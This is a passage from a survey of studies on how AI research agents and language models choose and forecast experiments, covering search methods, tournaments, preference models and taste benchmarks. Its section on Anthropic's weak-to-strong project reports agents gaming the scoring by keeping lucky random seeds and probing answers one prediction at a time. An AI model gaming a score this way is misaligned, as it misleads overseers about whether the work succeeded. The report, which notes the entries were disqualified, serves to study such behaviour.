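| Hard optimization puzzles (ShinkaEvolve) | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

So choosing which programs to build on according to their scores added little, if anything. ShinkaEvolve also differs from the simple methods in other ways, such as often editing programs instead of rewriting them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. And ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem. But Risi works at Sakana and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to favor the simple methods.

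AlphaEvolve's published results were still better than the random method's on five of the nine mathematical problems. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, while the random method found a way for 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap doesn't show that it was better at choosing what to try.

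Changing the search space helped more than changing the search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all the methods they tested reached 0.3482. Expert hints also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known way to pack circles into a square in all three runs with hints, and in one of three without them.

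Smith tested a loop that copies the scientific method. The agent states a hypothesis, predicts the result, runs the code and explains any difference from its prediction. The loop produced a DNA pattern-finding program that outscored a standard tool, 0.842 to 0.803, and ran 11 times as fast.

Smith then publicly committed to a plan for testing ten versions of the loop against independent attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten did no better than the independent attempts. The full loop did worse and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The most successful version gave the agent only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. The test covered one task with a fast automatic score, where a badly chosen trial wastes little.

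Random choice can also make a search less reliable. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for better mixtures of training data in which random choice replaced the usual selector. The best score so far rose to 41.17 by the eleventh step, but scores fell sharply after some of the good results. The rise is weak evidence for random choice, because the best score so far can never fall.

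### Tournaments between hypotheses

Many scientific ideas have no quick automatic score because testing them takes months in a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, uses language models to compare hypotheses before anyone tests them. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it works in rounds:

1. Some agents read the literature and write hypotheses.
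2. Other agents review the hypotheses for plausibility and novelty.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. It stages a debate for the leading ones and makes a quicker comparison for the rest.
4. The winner of each comparison gains rating points and the loser loses them.
5. Further agents combine or refine the leading hypotheses and enter the new versions in the tournament.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that A beats B is

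P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where *R* is a hypothesis's rating. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. This lets the system rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

But an Elo rating measures only what the judge prefers. Google found that higher-rated answers to difficult science questions were more often correct, which is some evidence that the ratings track correctness, but only for questions with known answers. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), which used GPT-4 tournaments to judge a different system, warns that relying on a single model as judge risks bias and circularity.

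Laboratory tests avoid the circularity. Some of the drugs Co-Scientist suggested for leukaemia inhibited cancer cells, but human experts had helped choose which suggestions to test. The successes also don't show how much the tournament added. Measuring that would require testing some of the low-ranked hypotheses too.

### Ranking candidates before running any

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, isolated the choice of experiment more cleanly. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started with AIRA-dojo, a greedy tree-search agent. It normally takes the program with the best validation score, writes one modified version and runs it. They added a selector, which they call a research preference model:

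1. The language model writes 15 modified versions of the best program.
2. The same model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. It reads their plans and code, along with earlier programs and their scores.
3. The agent runs only the winner and adds the result to the tree.

The selector only judges which of two programs is more promising, because language models were unreliable at predicting scores in early tests.

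A second variant runs small pilot experiments before the tournament, for example by training on less data or for fewer passes. It has about five minutes per step, which count toward the agent's total budget. Its instructions say 45 minutes because it otherwise tended to stop too early. When the agent is fixing a crashed program, this variant skips the pilots and picks a candidate at random.

Foster and colleagues tested both variants on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems taken from research papers. Each run had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, and each task had ten runs. The benchmark converts a result *s* into a normalized score:

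NS = (φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect score|

"Worst" is the lowest result any agent got on the task. If the worst agent is 50% accurate and the best published method is 95% accurate, an agent with 90% accuracy gets a normalized score of 0.70. Because of the logarithm, the same gain in accuracy counts for more near a perfect result, where gains are harder.

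| How the agent picks from the 15 candidates | Average normalized score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning alone | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after small pilots | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 |
| By running all 15 and taking the best hidden test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows are ceilings that no real agent could reach this way, because only the chosen candidate's running time counted towards the 24 hours. Reasoning alone closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and the lower ceiling, and reasoning with pilots closed about 70%. Both variants reached the random version's final score in roughly 15 hours instead of 24.

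Yet even the lower ceiling is only 0.064 above random choice. Most of the agent's success came from the quality of the proposals, the repeated trials and the validation score it used to choose which program to build on. The random choice was also among 15 ideas proposed by a capable language model, which may already reflect a good deal of taste.

The ceilings apply only to greedy choice, so a selector that also accounted for what the agent would learn from a run could in principle exceed them.

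The advantage over random choice is barely statistically significant. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either selector had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 50.7% for reasoning alone and 50.2% with pilots. Foster and colleagues tested one agent, one language model and one benchmark. They did not count reasoning time toward the 24 hours, but counting it would lower the score for reasoning alone only from 0.711 to 0.708.

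Foster and colleagues separately tested how much the pilots help, using 1,000 pairs of programs from older runs, with near ties removed. They counted a program as better if it or its descendants reached a higher test score, which favors programs that the older search had developed further. Three leading language models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reasoning alone, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent with five minutes for pilots was right 79% of the time, and four hours raised this only to 84%.

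The models were more accurate when their reasoning cited earlier results (68%) than when it did not (62%). They were slightly less accurate when they argued from the design of the neural network. Records of past trials may therefore be more useful to a selector than general opinions about design. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also suggests that selectors can learn from past research. When picking three of 16 experiments, a model trained on other research problems had a 52% smaller shortfall from the best available choice than the untrained model.

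*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) likewise includes random choice as a reference when it replays recorded experiments.

### Learning from large batches of ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests ideas in bulk. A language model describes each idea in ordinary language, a model turns it into code, and a cluster of processors runs the code and returns a score. The system ran an evolutionary search over ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas each, in which the model combined ideas that had beaten the starting method and proposed new ones unlike those already tried.

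| Task | Starting method | Search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a small model on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set level | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result on the first task came from a student in a Stanford class, and the best on the second came from a public contest. The contest record shows how much improvement the search missed.

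Trying many ideas accounts for much of the gain on the maths task. The best of 50 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed without any feedback raised the score from 48.0% to 60.4%, more than half of the full improvement to 69.4%. The search then found a simpler training method that worked better, and tuned its settings.

On the other task, GPT-5 did much better when it could learn from earlier rounds than when it proposed the same number of ideas independently. This may be consistent with what Gideoni and colleagues found, because their random method also let the model see earlier programs and generally did better than independent attempts. Seeing earlier attempts may help more than carefully selecting the best ones.

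Si and colleagues also used the scores to train an idea generator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. On the maths task, the average accuracy its ideas achieved rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve. On the other task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end.

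The training rewarded a high average, while research often needs only one excellent result. Suppose a simple idea always scores 50%, and complicated ideas score 70% when their code works, which happens only 30% of the time. If a failure counts as zero, the complicated ideas average 21%, so the training favors the simple idea. But in a batch of ten complicated ideas, there is a 97% chance that at least one scores 70%.

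This kind of training does sometimes improve the best results. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained a smaller idea generator and tested it on 51 competition tasks outside its training set. Its average score rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and its best score in three runs rose from 56.6 to 63.1. The best of three runs is a much easier target than the best of 128 ideas. Si and colleagues also trained on one problem at a time, which may have made it easier for their model to settle on a few safe answers.

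### How much variety helps

Audran-Reiss and colleagues examined 11,000 runs by research agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They measured the variety of an agent's plans by the Shannon entropy of the model types it planned to train in its first five ideas. An agent that divided its plans equally among four types would have an entropy of two bits.

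Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, but this could be because a stronger language model is better at both thinking of alternatives and writing code. So the researchers kept the language model the same and told some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and 8.4 points with Monte Carlo tree search.

About half of this loss came from two competitions, in which the agents with less variety kept trying to use a model called T5 and ran out of time without getting it to work. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had alternatives. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having other options when an implementation failed, which should matter less as agents get better at coding.

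*FML-bench* (2025) found that The AI Scientist and AIDE explored more widely than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and performed better overall. When the agent stayed the same and only the language model changed, variety did not determine performance. Agents' ideas may still lack variety, since *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found them 7.5% less broad than human papers in the same research areas.

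### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

Anthropic's project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, from April 2026, gave agents much more freedom over what to run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. They scored each training method by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

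A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could propose ideas, run experiments, share findings and submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success. The human baseline is modest, since two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total.

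People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the humans had. These short directions thus accounted for a substantial part of the final result by making the agents search more widely.

Wen and colleagues ask whether the agents needed taste or just diversity, and Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Neither reports a test in which the agents chose at random, so we can't tell from this project whether taste was needed. But some early trials suggest that the choices mattered. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work. Agents that developed their ideas as they went could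 run a small test first and change direction if it failed.

Wen and colleagues also argue that an agent can learn more from a failure than an evolutionary search that uses only the score can. If a method fails because its training becomes unstable, such a search may drop the whole approach, while an agent can read the logs, correct the settings and try again. They based these comparisons on development runs, not full-scale experiments.

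Some agents raised their automatic score by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the scoring.

The best method also worked on new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for code. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 for maths but made the results for code worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the success did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. One method gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect they had adapted it poorly to the larger model.

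## Measuring taste by predicted results

A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. If someone on the team with the H100 can foresee that removing duplicate pages will help, the team can make the change and use the two hours to test an idea whose result is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn give this reason for including a prediction test in TasteVal. Forecasting would then be one part of taste, and retrospective tests can measure it using experiments that have already been run.

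### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy on pairs. The forecaster reads about two experiments or methods and predicts which will do better, so random guessing scores 50%. Language models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, so some researchers present each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that guesses at random separately each time then scores 25%.

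Accuracy ignores how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score takes this into account:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters each pick the winner in 20 pairs, say how likely they are to be right, and get 14 right:

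| Forecaster | Stated chance of being right | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every pair | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 95% on every pair | 70% | 0.27 |
| C | 90% on ten pairs (nine right), 50% on ten (five right) | 70% | 0.17 |

A and C are calibrated, which means that their predictions come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. B is overconfident and scores worse than someone who says 50% every time. C is the most useful to a team with a limited budget, because the team could skip the ten comparisons that C predicts with high confidence, accept about one wrong prediction among them, and run the other ten. A's predictions are just as well calibrated but don't help the team choose which comparisons to skip.

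### From neuroscience abstracts to AI research ideas

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether neuroscientists and language models could pick the real abstract from a pair. Each pair contained a recent abstract from a neuroscience journal and a version of it rewritten with a different result. On 200 pairs, 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4% and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Counting only answers from the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest raised the human score to 66.2%.

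This task is quite different from choosing an experiment, because the forecaster has to notice which of two finished abstracts is more coherent. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered the neuroscience task easy and set a harder one. The forecaster reads descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and predicts which did better on most of the benchmarks in a paper that compared them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search earlier papers. It got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right, compared with about 52% before the extra training.

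Twenty-five experts, five for each topic, also judged 45 of the pairs, all about language processing. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, brought the experts' score to 60.0%. That is 27 correct pairs against the system's 29, and with so few pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experts' low majority-vote score is still striking, because most of them had published on the topic and they spent nine minutes on each answer.

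### Later tests

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which of two ideas scored higher on a particular benchmark, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After fine-tuning, a model with only 8 billion parameters scored far above GPT-5's 61.1%.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of programs that research agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) described an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and asked which recipe would end with the lowest error. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covered experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and many of its questions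 required a number or a written answer.

| Test | Questions | Guessing | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule and colleagues | 869 | 25% | — | 77.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 18,438 | 50% | — | 61.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | 500 | 33% | 51% average, 66% best | 76.4% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 405 | varies | about 20% | 26% |

The people in the third row were ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 of the questions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat all of them overall. But when the recipes differed only in network design, it scored 58% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38%, while the best researcher scored 64% (14 of 22).

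Predicting an exact score is harder than picking a winner. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict from descriptions of benchmarks how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o had done on them, from 0 to 100. On 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5 was off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the mean. On a smaller set, seven doctoral students who made 20 predictions each were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the mean.

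A team with thirty ideas also needs more than a winner from each pair. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy with *k* options roughly follows

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

as if the model knew the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guessed the rest. A model that scores 76.4% with three options would then know about 65% of the answers, and would still score about 66% with thirty options. Zheng and colleagues had a much less encouraging result. Their best model's accuracy fell from 61% on pairs to 31% when it had to find the best program in a longer list. The difference may come from how Ren and colleagues picked their questions. They kept a question only if the winner's worst of ten runs beat every rival's best run, which removes the close contests that a real list is full of.

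### Leaked answers, missing failures and surface cues

To keep models from answering from memory, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training data. Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after March 2025 and turned web search off. Luo and colleagues checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But cut-off dates stop working as models are updated, and a model trained in 2026 may have all of these papers in its training data. The artificial datasets in ArchitectureIQ avoid this problem, at least until the questions spread online.

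Web search can also leak answers. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the papers behind the questions became identifiable, so they built a restricted search tool that excluded those papers. They also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly posted papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 14 to 15 points, about the same as before. The results already existed, so this was not quite a prospective test, but the model was very unlikely to have seen them.

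Mule and colleagues did not put any idea in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets cover the same years, so the fine-tuned model may have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. They also tested it on 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later. Its score fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5 at 46.0%. GPT-5's score fell too, so these pairs were harder, but fine-tuning no longer gave an advantage.

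Pairs taken from published papers also leave out most of the ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues obtained another 33 pairs from an unpublished set of projects. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea in those projects. The system got 21 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues used a larger sample of unpublished work, made up of agent-written programs that include many mediocre intermediate attempts. The best model scored 61.5% on these, close to the 65% to 67% that leading models scored on similar pairs in the study of research preference models. These figures are probably a better guide to how well models can judge an agent's next step than the 77% on published ideas.

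A forecaster may also pick the winner using a superficial cue, such as a longer description. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a language model suggest other cues and tested 289 of them. For 34, accuracy dropped below 62% on the pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong idea. For example, the system tended to choose complex and specialised ideas. Mule and colleagues reworded the winning ideas without much effect, but one version of their model produced justifications that called an idea "more recent" even when the descriptions gave no dates.

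ArchitectureIQ shows the risk of such cues most clearly. A simple statistical formula, fitted to other questions of the same kind, scored 74.2%. A hand-built set of rules, based largely on how far each recipe would move the network's settings during its short training run, scored 78.2%, more than any language model. Ren and colleagues also built pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets, chosen so that the winner changed. Anyone who ignores the dataset can get at most one question in each pair right. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on a set of 25 such pairs, got both questions right in only three pairs, about what guessing would achieve. The models seem to pick recipes that usually do well, with little regard for whether the given dataset is an exception.

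### Good forecasts and bad choices

Even a flawless test of prediction would miss much of what makes a choice of experiment good. Suppose the team has time to test only one of two changes to its recipe. Adopting a change gains 4 if it works and loses 4 if it doesn't. Testing a change shows for certain whether it works.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 95% | 50% |
| Expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast | 0.05 | 0.25 |
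| Expected payoff without a test | 3.6 | 0 |
| Expected payoff with a test | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Value of the test | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The team should adopt A untested and test B, because testing B is worth ten times as much. A researcher who prefers experiments with predictable results would test A and have an excellent forecasting record. Two researchers who agreed on both probabilities would get identical scores on any prediction test, even if one of them wasted the trial on A.

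Choosing the least predictable experiment doesn't work either, because an unpredictable result can be useless. Which of two identical training runs will score higher is also a 50% question, and knowing the answer is worthless. None of these tests measure what the team would do with a result. They also supply the options, so they can't measure whether someone would have thought of change B.

Knowing which results are predictable may be closer to taste than predicting them. Sehwag and colleagues had experts and models rate how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. So although the best models answered more questions correctly, the experts would have been much better at deciding which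 experiments to skip.

Other studies found better calibration. In the neuroscience test, models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from how predictable each text was to the model, rather than asking the model for a rating. Zheng and colleagues did ask for a rating, and also found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Their agent, ForeAgent, runs a program only after the model has compared it with the alternatives. It reached its results six times as fast as an agent that ran everything, and scored 6% higher. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a similar system that predicts a program's full output, including error messages, and runs the program when its confidence is low. Forecasts can therefore help an agent choose, even if only three in five are right.

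### Overconfident agents

An agent choosing an experiment also has to predict whether it can carry the experiment out. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then had the same models review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
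|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A forecaster who said 77% every time and was right 22% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.47, almost twice as bad as always saying 50%. Gemini's estimates before starting were even higher, averaging 99%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about the same for good and bad work, so it didn't help tell the two apart.

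*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how overconfidence affects decisions. Models were offered a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After several failures, some models, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more selective and earned more, while others hardly changed. Both studies used older models, and coding tasks are not research, so today's research agents may be better calibrated.

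The same mistake can make a useful experiment look worthless. In the earlier example, where a method had a 30% chance of working at full scale, a pilot was worth 1.92. An agent that put the chance at 90% would scale the method up even after a negative pilot, so it would assign the pilot no value. It would predict a payoff of 8.6 but get 0.2 on average. Running the pilot and acting on the result would have brought an average of 2.12.

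## Measuring taste by agreement with experts, citations and later papers

A forecasting test needs a result to check the forecast against, and many research choices don't produce one soon enough. Nobody can say within a week whether a project on detecting deceptive AI systems was worth four months of two people's time. Testers instead compare a model's choices with what experts prefer, which papers other researchers cite, or what a field later publishes. All three measure what other researchers favor, which isn't always the best work.

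### What experts prefer

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. They built the test in three stages:

1. They collected 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals and then wrote new ones. This produced 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.
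2. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

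The researchers' first preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement was 68% among the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't produce a similar rise, so the discussion seems to have helped. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would generalize, and discussion is less likely to settle those.

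On the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

or about 5 points. Fable 5 was therefore almost two standard deviations above chance, which would be fair evidence if it had been the only model in the test. But the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. One sign of real ability is that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning.

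The gap between models and people is uncertain too. Four proposals appear ten times each, so the 92 pairs are not independent. On the 52 pairs without those four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the human estimate fell to 70%. Some of the gap also has little to do with taste. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

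The filter makes the answers more reliable by removing most of the hard cases. It excludes judgements where a researcher thought two proposals were nearly equal or wasn't sure. But a fellowship with more good proposals than places has to make these choices. Like the grant reviewers discussed earlier, a model could recognise weak proposals without being able to rank the good ones, and it could still do well on TASTE. The filter also left two researchers supplying most of the 92 answers, one with 38 and the other with 27, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches those two people.

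### Which papers get cited

Citations provide far more data than ten researchers can. In December 2025, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published *TastyBench*, which measures a model's taste by how well it predicts how fast papers collect citations. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by how fast they collected citations. They gave models summaries with the results left out and asked which of two projects a researcher should pursue, or which would collect citations faster. None of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, produced a ranking close to the actual one. The authors suspect the measure itself is flawed.

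Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained a model as a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. The judge used the titles and abstracts to pick the more cited paper. It had to pick correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

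| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same years as the training papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so a strong general model already knows a good deal about what gets cited.

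The two studies probably differ so much because Tong and colleagues set an easier task. Their pairs had clear winners, while every paper in TastyBench was on the same narrow topic and already had at least 20 citations. Abstracts also usually include the results, and a judge that knows a method worked can recognise a useful paper without being able to choose the experiment beforehand. Knowing the results may have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in TastyBench. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match, when it could read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often cover results.

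Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The proposer read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair of them. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, the larger of two proposers beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a majority vote of three other language models, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the proposer still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

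Citation counts also favour work in crowded areas. Suppose 1,000 papers a year appear on a fashionable topic and 50 on a neglected one. A minor idea cited by 3% of the fashionable papers gets 30 citations a year, while an idea that half of the neglected papers build on gets 25. Matching papers by field and date removes only part of this effect, because some topics within a field are more popular than others. Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on 245 pairs of papers with similar topics, and training still helped, so the judge had learned more than which topics are popular. The proposer had no such check, and because all its starting points were highly cited papers, it practised extending work that was already popular.

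A citation count also reflects both usefulness and attention. The judge's success at predicting online attention may mean that it recognises quality in general, or that it has learned what people like to talk about.

### What the field did next

A third approach uses a whole research community's later papers as the standard. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with over 11,000 papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026. The test covered six language models and four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

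The first score compares reading lists. The overlap between two documents is the number of sources they share divided by the number that either one cites. If each cites 30 sources and they share ten, the overlap is 10/50, or 20%. Zhong and colleagues take each document's best overlap with anything on the other side and average these for the proposals (*A*) and for the papers (*B*). The score is

2AB / (A + B)

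It is high only if the proposals resemble real papers and, taken together, cover most of what the field did.

The second score compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, another model reads the five most similar proposals and decides whether any of them matches it under each heading. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading, so rarer matches count for more. In machine-learning systems, a match on approach counts about two and a half times as much as a match on problem.

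Zhong and colleagues calculated a human level by comparing the 2026 papers with each other. The agents reached about 26% of that level for reading and 18% for ideas. The human level for ideas is only 11% to 14%, depending on the area, so the agents' average score for ideas was about 2%.

The next table shows how often papers on machine-learning systems had a match under four of the headings. Each agent worked on a broad topic.

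| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28% | 43% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 10% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The agents were much more likely to share a paper's problem than its approach, but so were the human authors.

The human papers had two advantages in this comparison. First, each paper on machine-learning systems had 5,187 others that it might resemble, while each set of proposals normally contained 300. When Zhong and colleagues had two models generate as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the number of proposals explains little of the gap. The second advantage, which is harder to remove, is that human authors had access to more recent work. Someone who published in August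 2026 could respond to seven months of results and models released after the agents' library stopped in December.

Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have had some of the papers in their training data. That doesn't seem to have helped them, since they reached 14% of the human level for ideas, while the two older models reached about 26%.

Even a perfect score for predicting later papers would be weak evidence of taste. A model that proposed exactly what the field was about to publish would give it only a few months' head start. The model would also copy the field's faults, including the preference for familiar subjects that Rzhetsky and colleagues found in biomedicine. A field can do better when some researchers try a less promising approach, as the earlier example of ten laboratories showed, but a model that always matched the majority would never propose one.

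Zhong and colleagues recognise that an unmatched proposal might be a good idea the field had missed, so they also had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas, had by far the lowest average overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but had the highest average of the six models, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Each model's average comes from only 16 proposals, but the results are strong evidence against ranking models by matching score.

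The proposals without a human counterpart did look weaker than those with one. Reviewers gave them 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper and about 71 for the papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly worse ideas, not missed opportunities. But the two groups of proposals had almost the same overall ratings, at 38 and 39. Reviewers also suspected that AI had written 86% of the proposals, which could have lowered the proposals' ratings. Most failures go unpublished, so it isn't surprising that the papers seemed more likely to succeed.

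### When researchers carried out the ideas

The reviewers in that study were guessing which ideas would succeed. Two linked studies at Stanford show how misleading such guesses can be.

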